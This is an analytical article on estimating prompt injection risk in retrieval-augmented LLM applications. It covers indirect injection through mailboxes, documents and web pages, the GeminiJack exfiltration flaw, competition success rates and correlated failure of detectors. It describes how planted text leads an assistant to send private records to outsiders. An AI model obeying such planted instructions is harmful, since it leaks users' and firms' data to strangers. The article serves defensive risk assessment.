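# Estimating prompt injection risk in a retrieval-augmented language model application

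## How retrieval opens a language model to planted instructions

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of building question-answering software on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own, the model can draw only on its training. A RAG application adds a search step that fetches passages relevant to a user's question and gives them to the model with the question. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) notes that the main attraction of RAG is that an operator can change the information available to the system without retraining the model.

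Retrieved passages often come from people who have no authority to instruct the application, and a model may treat a sentence in a passage as an instruction. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named this problem indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. Earlier work on manipulated prompts had mostly assumed that the attacker was the user.

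### One question, from documents to answer

Suppose a firm that services heating equipment runs a RAG assistant for its staff, and an engineer asks it what a replacement pump costs. The corpus, meaning all the documents, messages and pages the application can retrieve, contains the firm's manuals, its suppliers' price lists, some supplier web pages and a shared mailbox.

Most of the processing happens before the engineer types anything. Software collects the documents and converts them into clean, uniform text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists this as the first of seven stages in a practical pipeline. Conversion to plain text tends to discard colour, type size and position on the page, so white words on a white background, invisible to a reader, can end up looking like the rest of the text. The software then cuts the text into passages, called chunks, and an embedding model turns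 each one into a vector, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software stores the vectors in a database built to find similar vectors quickly, which *Improving Contextual Retrieval for Long Documents using Semantic Chunking* (2026) calls a "vector store".

When the question arrives, the application turns it into a vector too and looks for the stored vectors closest to it. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a question vector q and a passage vector d,

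sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖),

which runs from −1 to 1 and is larger the more nearly the two vectors point the same way. The application keeps the K passages with the highest scores; Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, used K = 5 in their experiments. Many applications do more than this. *RAG-TESTER* (2026) lists query rewriting, filtering on metadata, a mix of keyword and vector search, reranking and compression as optional extras. A reranker can run a second model over the question and each candidate passage together, which tends to give better results but, as *Derivation Prompting* (2026) points out, costs one model run per passage. Nearly all of this machinery scores relevance. Unless the developer adds a filter on where a passage came from, its author makes no difference to whether the application selects it.

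Next the application assembles a prompt. *PIDP-Attack* (2026), a study of attacks on RAG systems, gives a standard template. It opens with a sentence or two telling the model to answer strictly from the provided context and to say it doesn't know if the answer is not there. The retrieved passages follow, then the user's question, then a cue for the answer. The application joins these pieces into one continuous text, which is the model's context, everything it receives for this answer. The opening instruction is sensible because it is meant to stop the model from making things up, but it also tells the model to rely on whatever the passages contain.

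In the simplest design, the model's answer then appears on the engineer's screen. In others, a second program acts on the answer, perhaps by ordering the pump or emailing the supplier, and in some systems no person checks it first.

The corpus includes text written by outsiders. Suppliers wrote the price lists and the web pages, and anyone who knows the shared mailbox's address can write to it. Planted text is text containing instructions that an attacker has put into one of these sources. It may sit in the index for months until a user asks a question that resembles it closely enough for the search to select it. Exposure is the moment when planted text reaches the model's context. An application that searches the live web when the user asks a question has no index of its own to poison, but it still fetches pages written by outsiders.

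Retrieval also lets an injection reach more people. A malicious passage in a shared database can affect every user whose question retrieves it. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications* compares this with a simple chat program, where a person who types a malicious prompt sees the result on their own screen and other users notice nothing.

### Injection and two things people confuse with it

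NIST defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. In *direct* prompt injection, the untrusted input comes from the application's user. A customer might type something into a shop's chatbot that makes it ignore the shop's instructions and print them out. In *indirect* prompt injection, the instructions are in content that the model reads but the user did not type. The attacker does not need to use the application, and the user is often the victim.

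Jailbreaking is a user's attempt to defeat the model's own rules, such as a refusal to help with weapons. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a list of LLM security risks that many developers consult, calls jailbreaking a form of prompt injection. Simon Willison (2024), the software developer who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022, objects to conflating the two. By his definitions, which the blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection targets only applications that join trusted and untrusted text, while jailbreaking targets the safety filters inside the model.

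Willison's distinction is the more useful one for assessing a RAG application, even though the techniques overlap (NIST notes that planted text can borrow jailbreaking methods). A planted instruction might tell the model to email a spreadsheet to an outside address. Emailing spreadsheets is ordinary office work, and the model's maker has no rule against it. The instruction is harmful because it comes from someone who has no right to give it. A model could therefore refuse every jailbreak in a test suite and still send the spreadsheet.

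Knowledge poisoning means getting false statements into the corpus, with no instruction attached. NIST classes it under indirect prompt injection, and NVIDIA's article also groups the two, giving the example of an attacker who inserts invented side effects or dangerous doses into a database about medicines. The two are better kept separate, because even a model that never followed an instruction found in a retrieved passage would still repeat the wrong dose, since its task is to repeat what the passages state. A defence against planted instructions may therefore do nothing about planted falsehoods, and testing for one does not test for the other.

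### Three cases

The stock example of indirect injection is a CV. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post of December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a recruiter's system that instructs a model to score each CV against the job's requirements. One candidate has added hidden text asking for approval. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) analyses nearly the same case as a trusted prompt, which the system supplies, and untrusted data, which the candidate supplies. The definitions handle this one easily. The hidden text is an instruction, and the recruiter, who is the user, did not type it, so it is indirect prompt injection. It is no jailbreak, since approving CVs is what the system is for. (A candidate who invents a degree in plain view has done something closer to knowledge poisoning, which in this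 setting is just lying on a CV.)

Indirect injection does not need retrieval, and retrieval adds a step at which the attack can fail. David C's system scores every CV it receives, so text hidden in a CV is certain to reach the model. In a RAG version, a recruiter might ask for candidates with welding experience, and the hidden text would reach the model only if the search selected the doctored CV.

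A manual in the heating firm's corpus might give the pump's price as a tenth of the true figure. When the engineer asks for the price, the assistant quotes the manual accurately. This is knowledge poisoning if somebody changed the figure on purpose, and an error if a clerk mistyped it. Neither case involves an instruction, and the engineer sees the same answer in both.

False information is harder to distinguish from an injected instruction if the manual also tells its reader to disregard every other price list. In NVIDIA's main example, an application answers questions about people's favourite books, and an attacker adds an entry that names a false favourite and directs the model to set aside all other evidence. That counts as injection because part of the entry tells the model how to treat the rest of its context. But honest catalogues contain sentences such as "this list replaces all earlier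 lists", which is a plain statement of fact and may have much the same effect on the answer. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) sorts real web pages by whether the text acts as an instruction to an automated model or describes, quotes or explains. That seems about as good as a rule can be here, though two careful people would still sort some sentences differently.

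The third case is a web page on home wiring that asks any AI system summarising it to add that the page is no substitute for an electrician. As with the CV, the text addresses the model, the user did not type it, and the answer changes if the model complies. Khodayari and colleagues would count it as prompt injection, since they apply the term to every such instruction in a page. Their collection includes notices protecting a site's content, tests for catching bots, and attempts to manipulate reputations. The sites' own operators placed most of them. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of hidden text on the code-hosting site GitHub, instead separates attacks from other uses, such as hidden notes that projects leave for their own AI agents.

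Whether the caveat is an attack depends on whose interests it works against, and the user here probably loses nothing. It works the same way as an indirect injection but isn't hostile. An assessor should still care about it for two reasons. A model that adds the caveat has followed an instruction from a stranger's page, which is evidence about how it might respond to a worse request. A count of "injections" found on the web may also include many such caveats.

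### Why the model has no enforced boundary

David C's post is mostly about the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection, which security people find natural. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a web page asks for a surname, and the program behind it builds a query by pasting whatever the visitor types into an SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead may get the database to run it. This attack is nearly thirty years old, and it works because the program lets data pass as instructions.

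Prompt injection looks like the same mistake as SQL injection. Willison chose the name because of the similarity and traces both to "gluing together trusted instructions and untrusted input". NIST also calls the two flaws similar. David C agrees that they resemble each other but argues that the resemblance misleads people about how to fix prompt injection.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with placeholders and sends the user's values separately. The database fixes the command before any value arrives, so it treats SQL typed into a surname field as a surname. This works because a database processes instructions and data differently, and an engineer can enforce that separation.

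An LLM does not enforce a separation between instructions and data. Its context is a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), from which it computes what token is likely to come next. Both the developer's instructions and the text of the supplier's web page are tokens in that sequence. A developer can put a heading above the retrieved passages, wrap them in tags, or tell the model to treat them only as reference material, but these measures just add more tokens. They can make the model less likely to follow a planted instruction, sometimes much less likely, but they cannot guarantee that it will treat the passages only as data.

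Model makers mark each stretch of text with a role, such as developer, user or outside tool, and train the model to give some roles more authority than others. This gives current models something like a boundary, and the training helps, but the roles are learned tendencies. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that how text sounds can outweigh its label in a model's internal representation of who is speaking. David C describes the whole family of defences, including detectors, training and marking, as attempts to overlay a distinction on a technology that inherently lacks it.

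David C instead compares an LLM to a "confused deputy", the computer security term for a program that is tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The heating firm's assistant can open customer records that are closed to a stranger who writes to the shared mailbox. If the stranger's email gets the assistant to fetch a record and send it to him, the assistant is a confused deputy. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy" because he sees no fix that would make the confusion impossible.

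If David C is right, no patch will remove prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries removed SQL injection from the programs that used them. He tells security teams to expect some risk to remain and to beware of products that claim to stop it. NVIDIA is more hopeful. Its article says developers can prevent these attacks by sanitising input, which means cleaning or restricting text before it enters the database, although its conclusion mentions only mitigating the risk. The two views are closer than they look, because NVIDIA's detailed advice about limits on length and format suits restricted fields, such as one that accepts only a price, where no one can plant a sentence. Manuals and emails are prose, and a filter that blocks known attack phrases in them will miss rewordings, which David C says are endless.

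The NCSC argument is based on how current models work and includes no measurements. David C hedges it, saying there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection properly. The argument applies only to the model. Ordinary code around it can still enforce limits, which is why he advises developers to restrict what the model has the power to do. The argument's main limitation is that it doesn't establish how often attacks will succeed. An attack that no one can rule out might succeed every week, or might never happen in the life of the application.

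### Probability, impact and residual risk

Risk has two parts, probability and impact. Probability is how likely a harmful event is over a stated period, such as a year, and impact is how much damage the event would do. A control is anything the operator adds to lower either or both. For example, a filter on incoming documents lowers the probability, and a rule that a person must approve every payment can lower both. Residual risk is the risk that remains with those controls in place. If an operator cannot tolerate the residual risk, David C advises that the task may not be a good use for an LLM.

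Both parts depend on things outside the model. Suppose the heating firm runs two assistants on the same model, so any test score the model's maker publishes is the same for both. One answers engineers' questions from manuals that the firm's own staff wrote and checked, and shows the answers on a screen. The other reads the shared mailbox, can open customer records and can send email. An attacker can plant text for the mailbox assistant just by sending an email, but must get into the firm's document store or corrupt an employee to plant text for the manuals assistant. A successful attack on the manuals assistant shows an engineer a wrong sentence, which the engineer may well notice, while a successful attack on the mailbox assistant may send customer records to a stranger.

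Willison offers a quick check for one kind of impact, data theft. A system is vulnerable if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, a combination he calls the lethal trifecta. The mailbox assistant has all three. If the firm removes every way for the assistant to send information out, the theft fails, although the model is still as easy to confuse as before. Willison adds that the check covers only data theft. An assistant that can delete records can do damage without communicating externally. Even an assistant that only displays text can be dangerous, since it could show the engineer the wrong pressure setting for a gas boiler.

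## The event to estimate and the factors of its probability

Suppose the heating firm keeps a risk register, a list of what might go wrong with its systems, and the entry for the mailbox assistant reads "Prompt injection. Likelihood: medium. Impact: high." At the end of the year, nobody could tell whether the entry had been right, because it names a technique without specifying who uses it, against what, or what would count as an occurrence. Both an email that gets the assistant to add a harmless caveat to an answer and one that gets it to send out customer records would count.

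Those two outcomes differ in likelihood as well as in damage, so a single "medium" rating cannot be right for both. In the healthcare case study *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), an injection that directly alters a treatment suggestion is more likely to succeed than one that must hijack the coordination between several components, even if both start from the same place.

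### Writing the event down

The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA)*, from an industry consortium, has analysts begin with a sentence in which somebody breaches or impairs an asset and thereby causes a loss. For a RAG application, a usable sentence names the attacker, the entry point, the target, the harm and the period. The firm's entry might become:

> Within the next twelve months, an outsider with no access to the firm's systems emails the shared mailbox a message containing instructions, and the assistant, while answering an engineer's question, sends at least one customer record to an address outside the firm.

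Two people reading the same logs should now agree on whether this event happened. The sentence doesn't cover a supplier's hacked web page, a disgruntled employee, or a wrong pressure setting for a boiler, and each of those needs its own sentence if the firm is worried about it. The Open Group advises splitting a scenario when attackers differ significantly in capability, route or frequency, and keeping thefts separate from corrupted data and outages. Combining different attackers in one scenario can make the estimate wrong by a factor of five, as an example below shows.

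The Open Group's standard counts a loss only once somebody has observed it, which fits prompt injection poorly because an attack can succeed unnoticed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which, for most scenarios, an attack scored only if the model's final response gave no sign of it. The 464 participants made 8,648 successful attacks under these rules. A firm that counts only the thefts it notices may therefore arrive at too low a number. The rewritten entry counts every record sent, noticed or not, which seems the better choice as long as the firm keeps logs that would show it.

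### The chain of factors

The unit for counting attacks here is the campaign, one attacker's effort that gets planted text into the corpus. It may consist of one email or fifty. The expected number of harmful events is then

harmful events a year = A × R × F × E,

where

- A is the number of campaigns a year;
- R is the probability that the application retrieves a campaign's text at least once, so that it reaches the model's context;
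- F is the probability that the model follows the text at least once, given that the application has retrieved it;
- E is the probability that the harm is completed, given that the model has followed the text.

A successful campaign counts as one harmful event, even if its text misleads thirty engineers. The extra damage goes into L, the loss per event.

The factors can be multiplied because "given that" makes F and E conditional probabilities. F covers only the campaigns that reached the context, and E covers only those whose instructions the model then followed. The stages therefore don't have to be independent of each other.

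In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) gave a model 20 tasks that each required it to call several software tools in order, and planted instructions in the output of one tool. When the instructions were in the first tool's output, they reached the model in 18 of 20 runs, and the model followed them in 12 of those 18. The overall attack success rate is the product of these two rates, 18/20 × 12/18 = 60%. When the instructions were in the second tool's output, the overall rate fell to 20%.

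The overall rate fell the second time almost entirely because the model was exposed to the planted text less often. It encountered the text in only 7 runs and followed it in 4 of them. In most of the other runs, it finished the task before calling the second tool. The share followed fell from 67% to 57%, but there were too few runs to establish a real difference. An assessor who had only the two overall rates would wrongly conclude that the model had become better at resisting the text. The model, GPT-4o-mini, is small and old, so the rates themselves are no guide to current systems.

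The chain is a more detailed version of a general model used in security. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) derives the frequency of loss events from how often somebody acts against an asset and the probability that such an act causes a loss, called susceptibility. A corresponds to the frequency of these acts, and R × F × E splits susceptibility into stages that an assessor can examine separately.

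### From a yearly rate to a probability

A rate of harmful events is not yet a probability, and it can exceed one. Call the rate λ, so that λ = A × R × F × E. Divide the year into n short intervals, each with a probability λ/n of containing an event. The probability that nothing happens all year is (1 − λ/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−λ) as the intervals shrink. So

probability of at least one harmful event in a year = 1 − exp(−A·R·F·E).

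For rare events, the annual rate is almost equal to the probability of at least one event in a year. The FAIR Institute treats one event in 20 years as a 5% chance in the next 12 months, and the formula gives 4.9%. But at one expected event a year, the probability is 63%, and at three it is 95%.

The formula assumes that events arrive independently and at a steady rate. But attackers may copy a newly published trick, so that events come in batches. Suppose the firm expects an average of one harmful event every two years. If events arrive independently, the chance of at least one in a given year is 39%. If they always came in batches of five, the same average would mean one batch every ten years and a yearly chance of about 10%, but a year with a batch would have at least five events. These figures are invented, but for any fixed average, clustering makes a harmful year less likely and more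 severe when it happens.

### Per document, per query, per campaign, per year

Published success rates are rarely in the unit needed for the chain. For example, the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran gives several correct figures, but none of them is F. Participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648, or about 3%, succeeded. But participants could see the model's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and the same successes are 13% of the 67,634 attacks they submitted. For Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, 0.5% of attempts succeeded, yet participants found at least one successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios.

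*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that comes closer to the mailbox assistant. Participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant, and an email succeeded if the assistant read it, the defences missed it, and the model then sent a message with the right contents to the right address. In the main phase, under 1% of some 371,000 submissions succeeded. In one of the harder set-ups, where an email had to evade every defence at once, about 17% of the teams that tried eventually succeeded.

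A campaign is more like a team than a single submission, because an attacker can keep trying. But the contest gave teams feedback on each submission and no penalty for failure, whereas a stranger writing to the firm's mailbox may hear nothing back. The per-campaign figure for a comparable attacker therefore probably lies between the per-submission and per-team rates, which are very far apart.

Per-document and per-query figures need converting too. If an attacker sends 50 emails, A goes up by one, and R is the probability that the application retrieves at least one of the 50. Similarly, a per-query chance of retrieval must be converted to a chance over all the queries that staff will ask while the text is in the corpus. This is difficult because the queries aren't independent. In a simple system, repeating a question retrieves the same passages unless the corpus or the software changes.

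*SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter on 300 questions, with four kinds of planted page for each, which gives 1,200 outcomes per search method. The paper calculated uncertainty from 300 units instead of 1,200, because the four results for one question are repeated observations of much the same thing.

### What a hundred exposures add

Once the application retrieves a planted text, it may retrieve it many more times. Suppose, for illustration, that tests show planted texts succeeding in 1% of exposures, and that the assistant reads one such text 100 times in a year. If each reading is an independent chance, the probability of at least one success is

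1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

But the 1% could also mean that one planted text in a hundred always works and the rest never do. Reading the same text 100 times then makes success no more likely, so the figure stays at 1%. A test that tries each text once gives the same result in both cases. The table also includes a hypothetical case between the two.

| What lies behind an average of 1% | After 1 exposure | After 10 | After 100 |
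|---|---|---|---|
| Every text works 1% of the time | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| One text in ten works 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 7% | 10% |
| One text in a hundred always works, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A text with probability p of working on each of k independent exposures succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p varies between texts, the overall probability is the average of that expression over the texts. Putting the average p into the formula gives the same probability for one exposure but overestimates it for more. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in data on repeated attempts to jailbreak models. Individual prompts followed the formula, but for most of the models the average over all prompts rose much more slowly because some prompts had a tiny chance of working on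 any one attempt.

Measured success rates for prompt injection fall between the extremes. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5, which are 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. Independent attempts would give about 3% within 15. For the older Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Independent attempts would give 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred, so the gap widens with more attempts. These tests are only a rough stand-in for repeated exposure, because an attempt may be a fresh text rather than another reading of the same one.

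Dziemian and colleagues have more direct evidence. They reran a sample of successful attacks on the same models. On the Claude and GPT models, which were among the hardest to attack, at least half worked a second time, although the success rate per attempt on the Claude models had been around 1% or less. Texts evidently differ a great deal in how often they work, and one that has worked once is much more likely than average to work again. For the mailbox assistant, 63% is probably too high for a text picked at random, while 1% is far too low for one that the attacker has already tried out on a similar model. An assessor can tell the cases apart by running each test text many times instead of once.

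F, as defined above, already covers all the exposures in a campaign. Anyone who uses a per-exposure rate instead implicitly assumes that the model reads each text only once, or that further readings don't raise the probability.

### Why separate averages must not be multiplied

It is tempting to take R from one study and F from another and multiply them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90% of attackers are crude and 10% are skilled:

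| | Share of campaigns | R | F | R × F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 90% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Skilled | 10% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Average | | 0.099 | 0.095 | 0.045 |

The product of the two averages is 0.099 × 0.095 = 0.0094, but the true share of campaigns that get retrieved and followed is 0.045, nearly five times as high. The product is too low because 0.095 averages F over all attackers, including the many crude ones whose text never reaches the model. The model follows 46% of the campaigns that do get retrieved, 91% of which are skilled. The chain requires this conditional F, and 0.099 × 0.46 matches the true share up to rounding.

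The average of R × F equals the average of R times the average of F, plus the covariance of the two. The covariance is positive when attackers who are good at one stage tend to be good at the next. The competition results suggest that skill is concentrated. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of near-identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models, and four of the families each came from a single participant.

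Dependence can also make the joint probability lower than the product of the separate probabilities. In the main phase of LLMail-Inject, about half of the emails evaded detection, and the model called the email tool for about 11% of all emails. If these events were independent, 5.6% of emails would have both evaded detection and triggered the tool, but only 2% did. The model called the tool for 19% of detected emails and 4% of undetected ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between evading detection and achieving the attack's goal. Instructions clear enough for the model to follow may also be easier to detect.

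So an assessor can't assume that multiplying averages overestimates the risk, or even guess the direction of the error without knowing something about the attackers. The assessor can address this directly by measuring F on texts that the retriever selected and E on instructions that the model followed. Another remedy is to write a separate chain for each type of attacker and add the results, which is in effect The Open Group's advice on splitting scenarios. With 20 campaigns a year in the invented example, the 18 crude ones would contribute 0.009 followed instructions and the two skilled ones 0.9. Nearly all the risk comes from the skilled attackers, so an error in counting the crude ones would barely change the total. An end-to-end test avoids the multiplication, but its result still depends on who wrote the attacks.

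### Layers that fail together

A firm can make the same mistake when it combines controls. Suppose the assistant has two filters, each of which lets through 1% of crude attacks and 90% of skilled ones. With the same invented mix of attackers, each filter lets through 9.9% of attacks overall. Multiplying the two rates suggests that about 1% get past both, but the correct figure is 8.1%, because skilled attackers who beat the first filter usually beat the second too. The second filter therefore stops less than a fifth of the attacks that pass the first, while the firm believes it stops nine tenths.

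Data from Abdelnabi and colleagues show that real detectors do not fail independently. They ran four detectors on about 25,000 emails that had made the model call the tool. A text classifier missed 39.6% of the emails, two versions of a detector that reads the model's internal activations missed 23.9% and 11.9%, and a language model asked to judge each email missed 0.6%. If the four failed independently, together they would miss about 0.007%, or roughly two emails. They actually missed about 0.2%, or roughly fifty, which is about 30 times as many. That ratio is approximate because the published rates are rounded. The extra layers still helped, since the combination missed about a third as many emails as the language-model judge alone.

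Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that they fail independently. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where between 44% and 81% succeeded. Participants could reuse a successful strategy on other models during the competition, which may inflate those figures. The figures also come from models doing tasks, and a model that only checks emails might fare differently. Still, an attack that beats the strongest model is clearly more likely than a random attack to beat another model.

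When controls fail for unrelated reasons, the probability that they all fail is closer to the product of their individual failure rates. For example, a rule in ordinary code that lets the assistant email only addresses on a fixed list doesn't depend on how persuasively an attacker writes, so text that fools a classifier is no more likely than other text to get past the rule. When two controls both depend on judging text, the useful number is how many attacks the second stops out of those the first let through.

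## Who can plant text in the corpus, and how often anyone does

The heating firm's two assistants differ most in A, the number of campaigns a year, because planting text in the mailbox is much easier than planting it in the manuals. Nobody seems to have published a value of A for a system like either of these. From knowledge of the firm alone, an assessor can still work out who can write to each source, and can then look at how often people have tried to plant text elsewhere.

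### Write access, source by source

Write access here means being able to get text into the index, with or without an account on the firm's systems. The table describes typical arrangements, and a given firm's may be stricter or looser.

| Source | Who can write to it | Cost to an outsider | Checks on the way in | How long the text stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated manuals | A few named editors | High: an editor's account or cooperation | An editor reads each change | Until the next edition, perhaps years |
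| Staff wiki | Most employees | Moderate: any one employee's account | Usually none before publication | Until a colleague notices it or rewrites the page |
| Shared drive | Employees, and outsiders if the firm accepts files shared from outside | An employee's account, or almost nothing where outside sharing is on | Sharing settings and a virus scan | Often indefinitely, since few people delete old files |
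| Inbound email and support tickets | Anyone | Almost nothing | Spam and phishing filters | As long as the firm keeps its mail |
| Supplier files | The supplier's staff, and anyone who breaks into its systems | Moderate: the attacker must compromise or impersonate a supplier | A buyer may check the prices, seldom the rest | Until the next price list replaces the file |
| Open web | Each site's owner, often with sellers or commenters | Almost nothing for a new page, more for one the firm already reads | The firm's choice of sites, if it made one | Until the page changes and the software fetches it again |

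A is the sum of the figures for campaigns through each source, counting a campaign that uses two sources only once. The easiest routes usually account for most of the sum. If a firm guards its manuals carefully but lets the same assistant search its support tickets, an outsider will plant text by opening a ticket.

Most of the checks in the table are designed to catch problems other than prompt injection. A virus scan detects malicious code, and a spam filter weighs the sender's reputation and the usual signs of fraud. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign, analysed by the security company Barracuda, in which a phishing email also carried hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant. The email looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past reputation-based filters.

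The text can also outlast its source, because the index keeps its own copy. If a supplier removes a doctored page today and the firm's software next visits the site in a month, the assistant can keep retrieving the old text until then. The delay exposes the text to more queries, which raises R, but it doesn't raise A because nobody has started a new campaign.

Sorting sources by who can write to them has a weakness because trusted employees save text that other people wrote. They paste suppliers' emails into wiki pages and copy attachments to the shared drive. An employee's name on a file therefore doesn't show who wrote everything in it. AI assistants that help write documents may be another way for outside text to get in. En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), researcher Håkon Måløy's account of flaws disclosed to Microsoft, describes planted instructions that spread through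 Word documents.

### GeminiJack, a stranger's document in an internal search

Shared drives are the hardest row of the table to fill in, because staff tend to think of them as internal. In December 2025 the AI security company Noma Security publicly disclosed a flaw it had found and named GeminiJack. The flaw was in Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for working across a company's email, calendars and documents.

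Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* summarizes Noma's account of the attack. The attacker creates an ordinary-looking document, calendar event or email that contains hidden instructions. When an employee later runs a routine search, the system retrieves the attacker's item along with the company's own. Gemini follows the hidden instructions, even if the employee never opens the item, and searches the company's data for terms the attacker chose. Displaying the answer in the employee's browser then sends the results to the attacker's server.

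Only the first step belongs to A, and it takes the attacker one message. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* quotes Noma's example, in which an attacker shares a document about budgets "without notification". Any employee who later asked to see the budgets could retrieve it. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* describes a narrower version, in which the attacker shares the document with one victim, whose own search triggers the attack. The difference matters to an assessor because in Noma's example a single campaign can affect searches across a whole company.

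A stranger's document could get into a corporate search system through the data sources that administrators choose in advance, which the system can then read for every query. Email and document stores also hold whatever outsiders have sent or shared, so an attacker's file arrives in the same place as a colleague's. An administrator who selects these sources is probably thinking of the company's own email and documents.

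Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that Noma had described the findings accurately and that Google had mitigated the vulnerability, so the technical facts don't depend on Noma alone. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google changed how Gemini Enterprise works with its retrieval and indexing systems and separated off Vertex AI Search, a search product with the same weakness. Noma reported the flaw in May or June 2025 (published accounts differ), and the two companies had resolved it by November.

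Noma's research lead, Sasi Levi, told SC Media that Google has not disclosed the technical details of the fix. A customer therefore can't tell whether an outsider's document still enters the index. If it does, and Gemini has only become better at ignoring the instructions inside, A is unchanged and all the improvement is in F. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that indirect injection can't be solved once and then left alone, which is a reason not to assume the route is closed for good.

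Neither company has reported that anyone used GeminiJack against a real target. SecurityWeek describes only what attackers could have done, and SC Media describes a demonstration that Noma filmed. But the OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, classifies the case as an "AI incident" because, according to reasoning generated by a language model, the flaw led directly to harm. A machine-written note on the same page, about SC Media's article, classifies the case as only a hazard because Google fixed the flaw before any harm occurred. Anyone who estimated A by counting entries in such a database would count an attack that nobody has reported.

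### Two scans of the open web

The open web is the only source in the table that outsiders can search for planted text on a large scale. Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of injections, searched 1.2 billion URLs for them and reviewed the 27,860 matches, partly by hand. More than half of the matches were something else, such as tutorials or news articles about prompt injection. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million, spread across 285 hosts (roughly, websites).

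The sites' operators placed 80.6% of these injections. Contributors to platforms, such as people posting job adverts, placed 17.6%, and users writing comments placed 1.8%. So if an assistant finds an instruction on a supplier's website, the supplier is the most likely author.

Khodayari and colleagues classified the aims of a larger set of 15,387 injections, which includes finds from two services that scan internet-connected machines. One injection could have several aims. They classed 8,894 as attempts to disrupt AI systems, nearly all by making the model produce garbage. They found 4,093 meant to protect data from reuse, 3,096 to expose bots and 1,521 to improve somebody's reputation. Only 13, on ten hosts, were attempts to steal data.

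Khodayari and colleagues list disruption under offensive aims, but much of it targets crawlers and scrapers, the programs that collect a site's content in bulk. Many of these injections may therefore be a more aggressive form of defence by site owners. The thefts and the attempts to get a model to run commands mainly targeted customer-support assistants. These injections are few, but they most resemble an attack on the firm's mailbox assistant.

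Khodayari and colleagues also checked archived copies of the affected pages. Where a copy existed, 93% of pages already had an injection three months before the October 2025 snapshot, 77% six months before and 66% a year before. These figures overstate how long a typical injection lasts, because a snapshot is more likely to include an injection that stays up for years than one that is gone within a week. In January 2026, the researchers rechecked injections embedded in the visible structure of pages and found that about 34% were no longer there.

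How long injections last matters because the scan counted the injections present at one time, while A counts new ones. If the numbers are steady, the two are related by

number present = number arriving per year × average lifetime in years.

If 8 pages per million contain an injection in a snapshot and injections last two years on average, which would roughly fit the archive figures, then 4 pages per million gain an injection each year. If the average lifetime were three months, the same snapshot would imply 32 pages per million each year. Treating the 8 as a yearly rate assumes an average lifetime of one year.

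Google (2026) published a scan of Common Crawl in April. It searched for known prompt injection patterns, used Gemini to assess the intent of each match and whether the text looked out of place, and then had people check the results. Most of what it found was pranks, advice to AI summarisers, promotion of a business or attempts to keep AI agents away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading.

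Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and some to delete a user's files. It judged these attempts crude and thought many were experiments or pranks by site owners. It saw little use of the data-theft methods that security researchers had published in 2025. Anyone could have copied those methods, so their rarity is fair evidence that few serious attackers were trying prompt injection on the public web.

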